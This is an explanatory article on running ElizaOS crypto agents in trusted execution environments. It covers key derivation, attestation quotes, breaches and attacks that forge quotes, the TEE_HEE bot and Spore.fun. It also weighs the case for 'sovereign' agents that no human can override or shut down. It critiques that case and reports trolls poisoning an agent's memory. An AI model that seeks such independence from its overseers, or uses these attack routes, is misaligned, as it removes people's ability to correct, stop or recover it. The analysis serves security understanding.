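# ElizaOS agents in trusted execution environments: control of keys, sovereignty and accountability

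## How ElizaOS agents run inside a trusted execution environment

ElizaOS is open-source software for building AI agents, programs that use a large language model to decide what to do and then do it without waiting for a person to approve each step. The crypto project ai16z released it in 2024 under the name Eliza. *Eliza* (2025) presents it as an operating system for agents that work with blockchains, which its makers thought existing frameworks served badly. An Eliza agent runs in a loop. When a message arrives or a timer fires, the software gathers context, such as the recent conversation, a token price or the agent's account balance. It adds a "character file", in which the developer has written the agent's personality and instructions, and sends everything to a language model. The model's reply names an action, such as a post on X or a payment, and the software carries it out, stores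 the result in memory and waits for the next event. To make payments, the agent needs a crypto wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that crypto lets people create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. This suits an agent, because no bank would accept a program as a customer.

An optional plugin lets an ElizaOS agent run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer whose hardware keeps the machine's owner from reading or altering programs running there. Developers mostly use the plugin on the cloud service of Phala Network, a crypto project that rents out such machines. Supporters say this arrangement can prove that no human is operating the agent. Some call the result a sovereign agent, one that holds its own keys and resources with no human able to override it. Critics object that such an agent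 leaves nobody to hold accountable. Both positions depend on who can access the agent's keys.

### Why an ordinary server is not enough

A wallet's private key is a very large secret number. Software computes the wallet's public address from it, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from the address. To authorise a payment, the wallet software signs the transaction with the private key, and the blockchain network checks the signature. The network has no other test of ownership, so anyone who knows the key controls the funds.

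On an ordinary server, the key sits in a settings file or in memory. The operator, meaning the person or team that configures and deploys the agent, can open the file. The host, the company or person that runs the physical machine, can usually get the key too. Either could then use it from another computer to pay themselves, and the payment would look the same on the blockchain as one made by the agent's program. Operators can post on X in the agent's name in the same way. Oasis' *Multichain Wallet Control for Agents*, a post by the team behind a rival TEE service, gives the example of Talos, an agent that manages a treasury and whose users would have to trust the developers not to misuse its private keys if it ran without a TEE.

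### TEEs, confidential virtual machines and dstack

A TEE is meant to remove the need to trust the operator or the host. The processor isolates the protected program's memory so that no other software on the machine can read it, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the program a host uses to run its customers' virtual machines. Allen and colleagues distinguish two properties that a TEE can offer. Integrity means that the machine really ran the program it was supposed to run. Confidentiality means that outsiders see only what that program is written to reveal. An agent's wallet needs both, since keeping a key secret does little good if someone can replace the program that spends with it.

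Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single process, and developers often had to adapt their software to it. Newer designs such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual computer, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). ElizaOS's plugin relies on dstack, open-source software whose development is led by Phala. dstack runs ordinary application containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs) in a CVM. According to dstack's README, Intel TDX slows ordinary processor work by about 2 to 5 per cent, so performance is seldom a reason to avoid it.

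### What a quote contains

An outsider cannot see whether a distant server has a TEE at all. Remote attestation is the process by which the TEE proves which code it is running and on what hardware, and the signed statement that it produces is a quote. The security firm zkSecurity examined dstack for Phala in May and June 2025, and zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) explains what a TDX quote holds. Most of it consists of measurements, which are hashes, or fingerprints, of the code and settings that the machine has loaded:

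- MRTD is a measurement of the firmware that starts the virtual machine. Nothing can change it after launch.
- RTMR0 also reflects the firmware, RTMR1 the Linux kernel and its temporary start-up file system, and RTMR2 the kernel's start-up parameters, which include a hash of the main file system.
- RTMR3 identifies the application. dstack enters the application's ID, the ID of the particular instance, and a hash of the configuration that names the containers to run.
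- The report data is a field of 64 bytes that the program asking for the quote can fill as it likes.

The four RTMR registers are append-only, so software cannot set one to a chosen value. When software adds an entry, the processor replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new entry, so only the same entries in the same order produce the same final value. dstack supplies a log of the entries with the quote, and a checker can replay them to see whether the result matches. The checker can compute the expected values for the operating system with a dstack tool on any computer, even one without TDX.

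Finally, the hardware signs the measurements and the report data with a key that a chain of certificates links to Intel. A checker who trusts Intel's root certificate can therefore rule out a forged quote, provided that nobody has broken the hardware. The measurements only identify a program, so somebody has to read its source code to learn what it does.

### How the plugin makes a wallet key

The wallet key comes from a secret that no operator types in. When the CVM boots, dstack's software inside it obtains a quote and opens an encrypted connection to the key management service (KMS), which runs in its own TEE. According to Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery*, the KMS verifies the quote, checks that the measurements belong to an authorised application, consults a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) if the deployer has set one up, and only then sends the application its keys. In Phala's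 *Key Management Protocol*, the KMS derives all of these keys from one root key that only it holds. It uses a key derivation function (KDF), which computes a new secret from an existing secret and a label and cannot be reversed to recover the existing secret.

The plugin then asks for a further key and passes along a "salt", a string that the operator has chosen and stored in the setting WALLET_SECRET_SALT. Simplified, the steps are:

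```
application key = KDF(KMS root key, application identity)
agent secret    = KDF(application key, salt)
wallet key      = Solana or Ethereum key made from the agent secret
```

Solana uses the Ed25519 signature scheme and Ethereum uses ECDSA, and the plugin has a function for each. Each function always produces the same key from the same inputs, so an agent can still access its funds after a restart.

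Someone who knows the salt cannot recompute the key from it alone. ElizaOS's Python example passes the salt to the derivation function as its "path", and a path in dstack is only a label. Phala's *Get a Deterministic Key* states that the keys come from a master key tied to the application's ID and that other applications cannot derive them. An operator who knows the salt would still have to run their own code under the same application ID, extract the root key from the KMS, or break into the CVM. This is also why ElizaOS can accept a salt of only eight characters, which would be too weak if the wallet's security depended on it. Who may change the code matters far more, because an application keeps its ID when its configuration changes, as zkSecurity notes.

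ElizaOS's descriptions are imprecise about how keys are derived and whether they are tied to hardware. *Eliza in TEE*, ElizaOS's original tutorial, describes the plugin as deriving keys from the salt and the agent's ID. In the plugin's repository, however, the raw derivation function takes only a path and a "subject", a word such as "solana". The functions that also produce a quote take the agent's ID and include it in the data that the quote covers. The ID probably labels the key but isn't used to derive it, in which case two agents with the same salt in the same application would share a wallet. *TEE Integration*, ElizaOS's current guide, describes the keys as tied to the specific enclave instance, but keys from the KMS are not. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) explain in *Dstack* that they deliberately separated keys from individual machines so that an application can move to another machine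 when one fails or proves vulnerable, and still decrypt its data.

That portability makes the KMS a valuable target, because anyone with its root key can compute every application's keys. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways of running it. In the simpler version, every KMS node holds a full copy of the root key, so the service survives as long as one node does, but a single compromised node exposes the key. The alternative splits the key into shares, so an attacker must compromise a set number of nodes to rebuild it.

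### Asking an agent for its wallet address

The plugin attaches a quote to each key it derives. In an example from ElizaOS's tutorial, a user asks an agent for its wallet address. The agent's log then contains a statement of the agent's ID and public key, followed by the four RTMR values, a quote several thousand characters long, and a timestamp from December 2024.

The statement links the wallet to the TEE. It is more than a hundred characters long and does not fit in the 64 bytes of report data, so the quote has to contain a hash of it. A checker hashes the agent ID and public key and compares the result with the report data. If they match and the signature is valid, a program inside a TEE with those measurements attested to that public key. Without this comparison, a quote shows very little about a wallet. zkSecurity makes the same point about the certificates that dstack uses for encrypted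 connections, explaining that if the report data did not include the key, an attacker could present a valid quote with a different key.

In the tutorial, the user only pastes the quote into a website, the TEE RA Explorer, which verifies it. A careful checker would also replay the log, compare the operating system's measurements with the published version, and read the code of the containers named in the configuration. Few people who chat with an agent will do this, so most would have to rely on someone else's check.

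Verification fails in the tutorial's example, as ElizaOS warns it will, because the developer has set the plugin's TEE_MODE to LOCAL, which connects the agent to a simulator instead of real hardware. (DOCKER mode does the same for Linux users.) The simulator is an ordinary program that anyone can download. It answers the same requests as dstack and returns data laid out like a quote, with plausible measurements, so that developers can test an agent on a laptop. But no TDX processor has signed the statement about the agent's key, and the laptop's owner can read everything in its memory. A quote in the agent's log therefore proves nothing until someone has verified its signature. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough on the forum of the crypto research group Flashbots, lists fake attestation from non-TEE hardware among the possible attacks and counts an application's own developers among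 the possible attackers.

### What the operator supplies

For a real deployment, the developer packs the agent into a container image, sets TEE_MODE to PRODUCTION, and pastes a configuration file into Phala's website. ElizaOS's tutorial includes a sample. One line gives the container access to tappd.sock, the channel through which the plugin requests keys and quotes. Much of the rest is material that the operator brings from outside:

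| What the operator supplies | How it enters the CVM | What the measurements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet salt | Encrypted setting | The setting's name, not its value |
| Four X (Twitter) keys and tokens | Encrypted settings | The settings' names, not their values |
| Character file | Inside the container image | The file's location; its text only if the configuration fixes the image by its hash |
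| Access to a language model | Encrypted account key, with model names in plain text | The model names, not the account key or the model |

The encryption protects these values from the host. The operator's computer encrypts them with a public key from the KMS, and only the CVM receives the matching private key. But the operator typed the values in and can keep a copy. This hardly matters for the salt, for the reasons above, but it matters a great deal for the X account, because the account's owner can log in from anywhere and post as the agent. The makers of TEE_HEE, an X bot from 2024, set out to prevent this.

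zkSecurity also found that the host could replace the encrypted settings with its own before the machine started, since the public key needed to encrypt them is easy to obtain. The host could change only settings that the configuration allows, but in the sample these include the salt and the X credentials. A replaced salt would give the agent a different wallet without revealing the old one. zkSecurity rated the flaw as medium severity, and Phala expanded its documentation and planned a mechanism to authenticate the settings.

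In the sample, the developer can change the character file and the code without changing the configuration hash that RTMR3 records. The configuration refers to the image as "username/eliza-agent:latest", and "latest" is a movable tag, so the developer can upload a different image under the same name. *Trustless AI Agent*, Oasis' guide to running Eliza agents on its own TEE service, advises developers to name every image by its hash for this reason.

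The sample agent's language models run outside its CVM. It reaches Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, two models from 2024, through a service called RedPill. On each turn of the loop, the agent sends a prompt and receives the text that determines its next action, and its quote covers nothing that happens between those two steps. A person who could tamper with the replies could steer the agent's spending, within any limits its code sets, without seeing the private key. dstack supports graphics processors with TEE protection, so a developer could also run an open model under attestation, but the sample does not.

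### The plugin in late 2026

The plugin is still available in late 2026, in TypeScript, Rust and Python versions. Phala is the only vendor in its repository. ElizaOS's current guide also gives a one-line command for deploying to Eigen, another crypto infrastructure provider, but the guide's vendor setting accepts only "phala". The plugin appears to get little maintenance. The Python package is still an alpha release, the repository's history shows seven commits, and the example in *TEE Plugin*, a newer ElizaOS reference page, sets TEE_MODE to "sgx", a value that appears in none of the plugin's other instructions.

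Phala was one of several options. ElizaOS published a separate plugin for Intel SGX, which runs the agent inside Gramine, software that lets unmodified programs work in an SGX enclave. ElizaOS's *Marlin TEE Plugin* describes another plugin for Marlin's Oyster platform, where a user types "attest yourself" and the agent replies with an attestation. The setup in Oasis's guide needs no Eliza plugin, because Oasis's own software handles attestation and secrets outside the agent. Phala had the closest tie to the project, however, and Phala (2025) announced support for the test version of Eliza's second release on 17 March 2025, the day that version came out.

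ElizaOS's guide describes the TEE as optional and says "Most agents don't need it". It recommends one for developers whose users cannot rely on the developer's word alone.

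## What attestation proves about who controls the keys

When supporters say that no human operates an agent, they mean that it has sole control, which is when only the agent's program can use its keys and accounts. An attestation quote cannot show this directly, so a checker has to read the source code to see whether the program ever lets a key out. People often confuse sole control with running known code, making one's own decisions, or being impossible to switch off.

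Knowing which code runs in a TEE is necessary but not sufficient to establish who controls the keys. A program can be public and match its measurements exactly, yet still send its wallet key to the developer or contain a flaw that an attacker can use. In November 2026 an attacker broke into a server of NEAR AI, a company that runs language models in TEEs, through SGLang, the open-source software that served the models inside the TEE. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests that customers had sent in confidential mode. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out in August that SGLang's control functions had no password, according to Andrew Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), but they missed the two other flaws that the attacker used.

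Software can have sole control of an account without making its own decisions. A ten-line script that posts the weather could have sole control of its X account. So could a language-model agent that does whatever its developer wrote into the character file or a stranger planted in its memory. Truth Terminal, a popular chatbot on X, lacked sole control even though a model wrote its posts. Nous Research points out that a person had to copy them to X by hand and could have changed any of them.

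As for switching an agent off, a TEE protects secrets from the host, but the host still supplies the electricity.

### TEE_HEE

The clearest attempt to prove sole control was TEE_HEE, an X bot that went live on 29 October 2024. Members of Nous Research, an AI company, built it with Teleport, a project at Flashbots. They wanted to solve what they called the "mechanical turk problem", in which an audience cannot tell whether a person is secretly making an AI's decisions.

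The bot's Ethereum wallet was easy to secure, because the program could generate the private key inside the TEE and never send it out. The X account was harder, because a human had opened it and knew the password, and no one can prove that they have forgotten a password. The developers therefore had the program take the account away from them. They gave it the login for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that the email account had no recovery option, then changed its password to a new one generated inside the TEE. It then logged in to X through an automated browser and changed that password as well. Finally, it switched the X account to the email address it now controlled and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.

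Immediately after resetting the password, the program requested a quote with the account's name in the report data. X took no part in the attestation and a processor cannot tell who knows a password, so proof of the reset depends on the order of these steps. Intel's signature ties the quote to TEE_HEE's program, and the source code shows that the program puts the account's name in a quote only after changing the password. A genuine quote with that name therefore means the password was changed. Someone who had not read the source code would learn only that some program in a TEE knew the name of an X account.

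TEE_HEE's developers could not publish its configuration file because, in the early version of dstack they used, the file also contained secrets such as API keys. Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* describes a workaround using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about some data without revealing the data. The proof showed that the file with the measured hash contained a line naming the right container image, but it covered only that line. A checker had to trust that the rest of the file, which included start-up arguments and settings, did not give the developers a way in. A checker also could not rebuild the operating system from source and be sure of getting the same fingerprint, because Phala had not yet made the build fully reproducible.

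The makers disclosed these limits. They trusted OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to model providers, to run the bot's language model faithfully. They could also unplug the one machine the bot ran on. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account's credentials to a log so that the administrator could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The public code included this release, so it did not contradict the proof, but the proof of sole control over the X account covered only the first week.

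The experiment seems to have ended badly. *Setting Your Pet Brick Free* says that someone reported the account and that X suspended it, blocking access for six days. Its anonymous author was promoting a rival bot with its own token, so this is weak evidence, and it leaves open whether the seven-day release ever happened. The suspension is still plausible, because no quote covers X, which can close an account or give it to someone else, whoever has the password. The makers had mentioned that the bot could reduce this dependence by signing each post with its wallet key, with only signed posts treated as genuine. The signatures would still show which posts were the bot's if the account changed hands.

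TEE_HEE also prompted an early overstatement of what attestation can do. About half an hour after the announcement, someone created a token called $TEE, which traders soon valued at $45 million. Phala told readers that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the bot had no link to the token. The data could show that the bot's code did not create tokens, but not what its developers or anybody else did on other computers.

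TEE_HEE was probably not an ElizaOS deployment, although some accounts describe it as one. The makers' post describes an agent loop running on dstack and never mentions ElizaOS, and the excerpt of the project's README in the directory Ecosyste.ms lists dstack, Docker and OpenRouter. According to Phala's timeline, the founder of ai16z reposted the idea on the evening of the launch. The sample quote in ElizaOS's TEE tutorial dates from that December. TEE_HEE more likely influenced ElizaOS's TEE plugin than the other way around.

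### Who can approve new code

In TEE_HEE's version of dstack, the application's ID was a hash of its configuration file, so different code would have been a different application. Most developers want to be able to fix bugs, so in today's dstack an application keeps its ID and its keys when the configuration changes. Whoever can approve a new version can therefore approve one that copies the wallet key out.

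An attestation quote from the current version doesn't prove sole control of the wallet key. The key stays the same from one version to the next, so an earlier version may already have leaked it, and a later one still could. To be confident of sole control, a checker needs a record of every version that has received the keys and has to know who can approve the next one. Miller describes public logs of old attestations and code changes that would provide the record of versions.

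On Phala Cloud, who can approve a change to a CVM depends on the type of KMS. With the off-chain KMS, Phala's own cloud service handles approval. A customer logs in and changes the CVM through Phala's API, the interface software uses to send commands to the service, and the KMS then gives the changed machine its keys. In practice, anyone with access to the customer's account can approve a change, and so can Phala, whose software accepts or rejects requests.

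With the on-chain KMS, a smart contract determines which versions of the agent may receive the keys. Whoever controls the contract must approve each new version through a public blockchain transaction. If the developer's own wallet controls the contract, the developer can still approve any version, though not in secret. The developer could instead hand control to a group whose members must agree, or give up the power to change the contract, but giving up that power would also prevent anyone from fixing the agent's bugs.

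### The Phala Cloud breach

A breach of Phala Cloud on 31 May and 1 June 2026 tested the off-chain arrangement. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a few of the API's functions for changing a CVM did not check that the requester owned the machine. An AI coding assistant had helped to write the most important of these functions, and neither Phala's tests nor its reviewers caught the missing check. The attacker used that function to replace a script that runs inside a CVM just before the containers start and can read the machine's decrypted secrets. The replacement script copied those secrets to an external server.

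Phala treats roughly 100 CVMs as compromised. The attacker could read their decrypted settings, passwords for private image stores, and the application keys that the KMS had derived for them. The attacker could not access files inside the containers, because the containers had not started yet. The bug did not affect CVMs that use the on-chain KMS, which Phala changes by a different route. The attacker did not compromise the TEE hardware or the KMS's own keys.

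The post-mortem does not mention whether any of these machines ran ElizaOS agents. For one that did, the breach would have been about as bad as possible. The plugin computes the wallet key from the application key and the salt, and the attacker could have taken both, along with the agent's X credentials. Phala tells customers that once they have redeployed and destroyed the old CVM, the exposed application keys can no longer be used. That cannot be true of a wallet key derived from them, which would go on working for the thief, so the agent's owner would have to move the money to a new address first. (Phala's checklist does tell customers to look for wallets that the exposed secrets unlock.)

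A fresh quote would probably have shown the change, but too late to protect the secrets. Phala's account does not address whether the start-up script is part of the configuration that RTMR3 records. If it is, as seems likely, every quote made after the restart would have differed from the earlier ones. However, the script ran during the restart that installed it, so the secrets had gone before anyone could ask for a new quote. A user would also have needed the old hash for comparison, and some way to tell an attack from a routine update. A customer reported something odd about 16 hours after the first unauthorised change, before Phala's own monitoring had detected anything.

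The better time to stop such a theft is when the KMS checks whether to release the keys. The off-chain KMS evidently released them because Phala's API had accepted the change. A KMS that checked a contract would have found no approval for the new configuration, again assuming the configuration includes the script. The bug did not affect the on-chain machines, which is some evidence for that design, but only from a single incident. A thief with the contract owner's wallet could still approve malicious code.

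### When the quote itself is unreliable

The attacker in that breach left the attestation system alone. Other work in 2025 and 2026 found ways to make it certify something false.

One weakness was in dcap-qvl, the library that verifies quotes for dstack. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave signs each machine's quotes, but dcap-qvl did not require the signer to be the authorised enclave, so it could accept a forged quote. Rahul Saxena of Bluethroat Labs reported the flaw in January 2026. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) disclosed it in February and rates it as critical. The verifier also reported when a machine's security patches were out of date or Intel had revoked its status, but did not reject such machines. Phala fixed both problems and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

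A client can also verify a genuine TEE and still end up sending data to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation quote to an encrypted connection, and all seven allowed this.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025 researchers disclosed one called TEE.fail. An attacker with physical access to a server attaches equipment to the memory connection and extracts the key that signs the server's quotes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost at about $1,000 and the time at about 15 minutes. The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's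 highest trust level. Intel considers such attacks outside TDX's scope, and no software update can remove the weakness.

A forged quote can expose keys on machines that the attacker has never touched. WireTap, which describes a related attack on SGX, reports using a forged attestation to join the test network of the blockchain project Secret Network and obtain the secret seed that the network shares with trusted nodes. A KMS that accepted a forged quote would release an application's keys in much the same way.

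A cheaper attack followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a device that costs less than $200 and makes a server's memory silently drop some of the processor's writes. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access to the server. The researchers used the device to change the launch measurement on a fully updated TDX system, so that an attacker-controlled virtual machine could pass as a trusted one.

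The remaining defence is the physical security of the building. A large data centre has guards, cameras and biometric locks, so a stranger with a briefcase of equipment is unlikely to get in. But a standard TDX quote does not include the machine's location. The Ritual engineer notes that a machine in a basement can run Google's published firmware and produce a quote that looks just like one from Google's cloud. Phala responded to the 2025 attack by telling customers they did not need to do anything and promoting Proof-of-Cloud, a scheme for verifying that a machine is in a known facility. If the scheme works, customers can rule out a machine in a basement, but they still have to trust whoever runs the facility, which a TEE was partly meant to make unnecessary.

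Intel's position is stronger, since every check ends at its root certificate. The Ritual engineer suspects, while calling the idea speculative, that chip makers keep the root secrets of the processors they sell and that a government could compel them to disclose these secrets. If so, a government that could also compel the cloud company would have both the encrypted data and the means to decrypt it.

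### The inference breach of November 2026

Phala also runs language models in TEEs for other people's software, and that service had a simpler failure. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI providers about two million prompts containing fake secrets and watched for attempts to use them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. OpenRouter removed three providers without naming them. Miller identifies Phala as apparently one of them, and OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to an incident report from Phala.

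Miller writes that the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller believes the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. An outside developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic.

An agent has no reason to put its wallet key in a prompt, so a theft like this would normally expose its conversations and plans but not its funds. The case is still a reason not to take a TEE for granted. Phala uses TEEs as a selling point for its model service, yet it left a live server in bypass mode, and a customer who never asked for an attestation quote had no way of knowing.

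For an ElizaOS agent on Phala Cloud whose language model runs elsewhere, this leaves each party with some power:

| Party | What it can still do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approve code that copies the keys out; use any password or token it kept | A contract that the operator does not control; passwords made inside the TEE |
| Host | Switch the machine off; with physical access, read its memory or forge quotes | The data centre's security and staff |
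| Whoever runs the KMS | Withhold keys after a restart; compute every application's keys if they extract the root key | The KMS's own TEE; splitting the root key between machines |
| Chip maker | Certify a false quote, by choice or under a legal order | Its reputation |
| Model provider | Read prompts; alter or refuse replies | Spending limits in the agent's code; a model that runs under attestation |

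## The case for sovereign agents

Supporters of sovereign agents want to reduce those powers until nobody can overrule the agent. Such sovereignty goes further than autonomy, although people often use the two words interchangeably.

### Autonomy and sovereignty

An autonomous agent acts without continuous human oversight. A sovereign agent also has no higher power that can override it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses "sovereign" in a narrow technical sense, for a system whose operation no single party can end. An agent on an ordinary cloud server may work for weeks without instructions, yet it isn't sovereign, because the cloud company can delete it. A smart contract with three fixed rules has almost no autonomy, but if its author left out any way to change it, no one can change it alone, including the author.

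This definition is limited to "no single party", so two companies acting together might still stop an agent that meets it, and so might a court with jurisdiction over both. Hu and Rong treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. An agent has more of it if many independent machines can run it, if it alone holds its keys, if nobody can change its code, and if it has enough money to survive losing a provider. An agent can also be sovereign over a single matter. Their example is Freysa, which guarded a prize fund while people tried to talk it into paying out. Nobody could overrule its decisions about the fund, but it wasn't sovereign over anything else.

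Allen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels. They use "intelligence autonomy" for the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of a fixed program, and "execution autonomy" for resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Blockchain developers usually mean execution autonomy when they call a smart contract autonomous. Today's AI agents have plenty of intelligence autonomy but often lack execution autonomy.

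Owning a wallet lets the software pay for things without a person approving each payment. Allen and colleagues call this automation and point out that software can also do it through ordinary financial services. A wallet does not make the model more intelligent or harder to shut down, so the case for sovereign agents has to rest on the TEE.

### The argument from trust

The main argument is about trust. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, the post that introduced TEE_HEE, supplies most of it, and Phala Network's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025) adds the conclusion:

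1. People cannot prove that they have given up access to a secret.
2. An operator with access can steal the agent's funds or impersonate it.
3. A TEE can remove that access, and outsiders can verify that it has.
4. So users can rely on the agent without trusting its makers.

People can't forget a password at will, but critics can reasonably object that users don't need them to. Five people can share a wallet that requires three signatures, or a smart contract can cap withdrawals, so no one person knows enough to empty the account. Nous Research replies that exclusive ownership requires storing secrets and computing on them in private, which it thinks only TEEs make possible. It rejects the main cryptographic alternatives, including multi-party computation, which splits a secret between several computers. The reply is convincing for an X account, where one password gives full control, but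 less so for money, because a shared wallet already removes the need to trust any one person, provided the signers don't collude.

It is also true that an operator with access can steal from an agent or impersonate it, but operators have reasons not to steal. They are often identifiable, with reputations to lose and assets that a court can seize. Supporters reply, with good reason, that deterrence depends on detection, which is hard when the operator's actions look like the agent's own. But access also lets an operator recover funds or stop an agent that has gone wrong. TEE_HEE's makers seem to have valued this, since they arranged to get the account back after a week.

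Whether a TEE can remove the operator's access depends partly on the hardware, and some of the sharpest critics of that hardware want the technology to succeed. Foresight Institute's *Quintus Kilbourn*, a profile of a chip developer, states that TEEs are less secure than people assume and that AI increasingly runs on hardware that nobody can independently check. Kilbourn's project is building chips that users can verify themselves. In *Project T-TEE*, a discussion on the Flashbots forum, Julio also calls for TEEs to be made with open-source hardware and software.

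Another post on that forum, *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, replies optimistically that manufacturers could publish more of their designs and that independent laboratories could inspect randomly chosen chips for backdoors. Developers could also split a secret across devices from several manufacturers, so that one bad supplier could not expose it alone. The post adds that security is not binary. These points are reasonable, but they concern TEEs that people might build. An ElizaOS agent on Phala's cloud today typically relies on one manufacturer's processor, whose design the public cannot inspect.

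Even perfect hardware would not justify trusting an ElizaOS agent the way people trust a smart contract. Phala calls the goal an "unruggable" agent, after the "rug pull", in which a crypto project's makers disappear with investors' money. It asks whether people can trust AI agents as they trust smart contracts, and predicts that investors will rely on guaranteed execution instead of human promises. But while a smart contract's code determines what the contract will do, an ElizaOS agent's actions depend on a language model's output, which nobody can predict from the agent's code. Allen and colleagues note that even someone with full access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has no generally effective way to find a backdoor planted during training.

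A supporter can still make the narrower claim that the developer cannot interfere after launch. This would be valuable because an investor would no longer need to worry that the developer might later take the money. But the investor would still depend on the developer's competence and honesty in choosing the model, writing the character file and setting any spending limits, and mistakes would be harder to correct.

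### Censorship and property

Two other claims often accompany the argument from trust. The first is that sovereign agents resist censorship. Allen and colleagues find this defensible for payments, since a blockchain can process an agent's transaction on the same terms as a person's. Supporters also point to networks where many independent owners rent out computers for cryptocurrency. If a provider rejects an agent that can pay, the agent could in principle move to another machine.

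One objection is that agents also depend on services that can refuse them, as X did when it reportedly suspended TEE_HEE. Nous Research suggests that platforms could run part of their login systems in TEEs. This would make it easier for an agent to prove that it alone controls an account, but the platform could still close the account.

The other claim is that agents can own property. Nous Research describes an agent's accounts as its property and defines true property as "what one can independently defend". This definition confuses possession with ownership. Someone with a stolen bicycle and a good lock can defend the bicycle but does not own it. Hu and Rong's paper draws on the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who distinguishes control, which force or technology can secure, from authority, a right that others recognise. A private key gives an agent control of money, but current law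 does not recognise the agent as a person that can hold rights, so the agent has no authority over that money in Krasner's sense.

Supporters could point out that the distinction makes no difference to moving tokens on a blockchain, where the network checks only the signature. To rent an office or sue a supplier that took payment without delivering, however, the agent needs a person or company to act for it.

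Ritual, a blockchain company, goes further and writes that a system without its own keys, memory, computing power, internet access and money "is not an agent yet". This is Ritual's own definition, and it would exclude most of the software that people now call agents. Ritual concedes that TEEs are "not the whole of autonomy".

### Spore.fun

Phala's founder, Marvin Tong, wanted agents free of human control for a different reason. In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, Tong (2024) argued that AI designed only by humans would inherit human limitations, so agents should create other agents and evolve by natural selection. Tong and the Phala team launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 to try this out, with ElizaOS agents running in Phala's TEEs.

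Each agent first issued a token on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain. It promoted the token on X and was supposed to pay the rent for its TEE from the proceeds. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. Its program then created a wallet and a token for the child agent and copied the parent's settings, with random changes to settings such as how often to post. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down and transfer its remaining money to a common treasury. Tong warned readers not to invest lightly and said their role was to witness and support the experiment.

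In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the project between January and April 2025. They collected 946 posts and 16,268 replies by the original agent. These add up to 17,214, though the paper gives a total of 17,232. They also traced the agents' transactions on Solana and interviewed two of the project's core developers for an hour each.

The basic mechanism worked: agents issued tokens, posted on X and reproduced when they reached the threshold. People made the original agent, which had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still alive, with a token valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet. It had a head start, and one family tree is too little evidence to conclude that it survived because people, rather than another agent, made it.

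Hu and Rong's evidence shows that people influenced how Spore.fun's agents evolved, although Phala advertises the process as happening "without human intervention". The most basic human influence was built into the rules, which measured an agent's fitness only by what traders would pay for its token. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" when Adam and Eve appeared that speculators bought the two agents' tokens almost immediately, before either agent had done much to justify the demand.

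Traders using "sniper" bots nearly ended the experiment. An agent's wallet is visible to everyone on the blockchain, so these traders could watch for the money that a parent set aside to launch a child. Their bots bought the child's first tokens in the same block as the launch, when the price was lowest, leaving little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", by which they presumably mean the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent survived.

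Developers responded with two patches. The first spread the launch money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but buyers of the other six complained that they had lost out. Under the second, the agent launched candidates one after another, dropped any with suspicious early buying, and announced a token's address only when its buyers looked genuine. Because people wrote these patches, the agents' most important adaptation did not evolve. Hu and Rong describe the process as a co-evolutionary arms race, but elsewhere in the paper they list the anti-sniper patches among "developer interventions" and call them crucial to the survival of later generations.

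Trolls on X also manipulated an agent through its memory, repeating an insult until it filled the memory and the agent began to echo it.

Hu and Rong give more weight to a disagreement between Adam and Eve. The two had identical code, but when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to two weeks of different experiences and stress that it doesn't show conscious intent. But experience may not explain it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same memory could also have given different answers, and nobody ran the comparison many times. It was a person, Tong, who then wrote a memo turning the two posts into separate economic rules for each line of descendants.

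The agents were also subject to X's rules. X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires accounts that use its developer tools to have a verified phone number. In April 2025 it introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts, under which it can suspend bots it considers manipulative. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents' sovereignty was "provisional".

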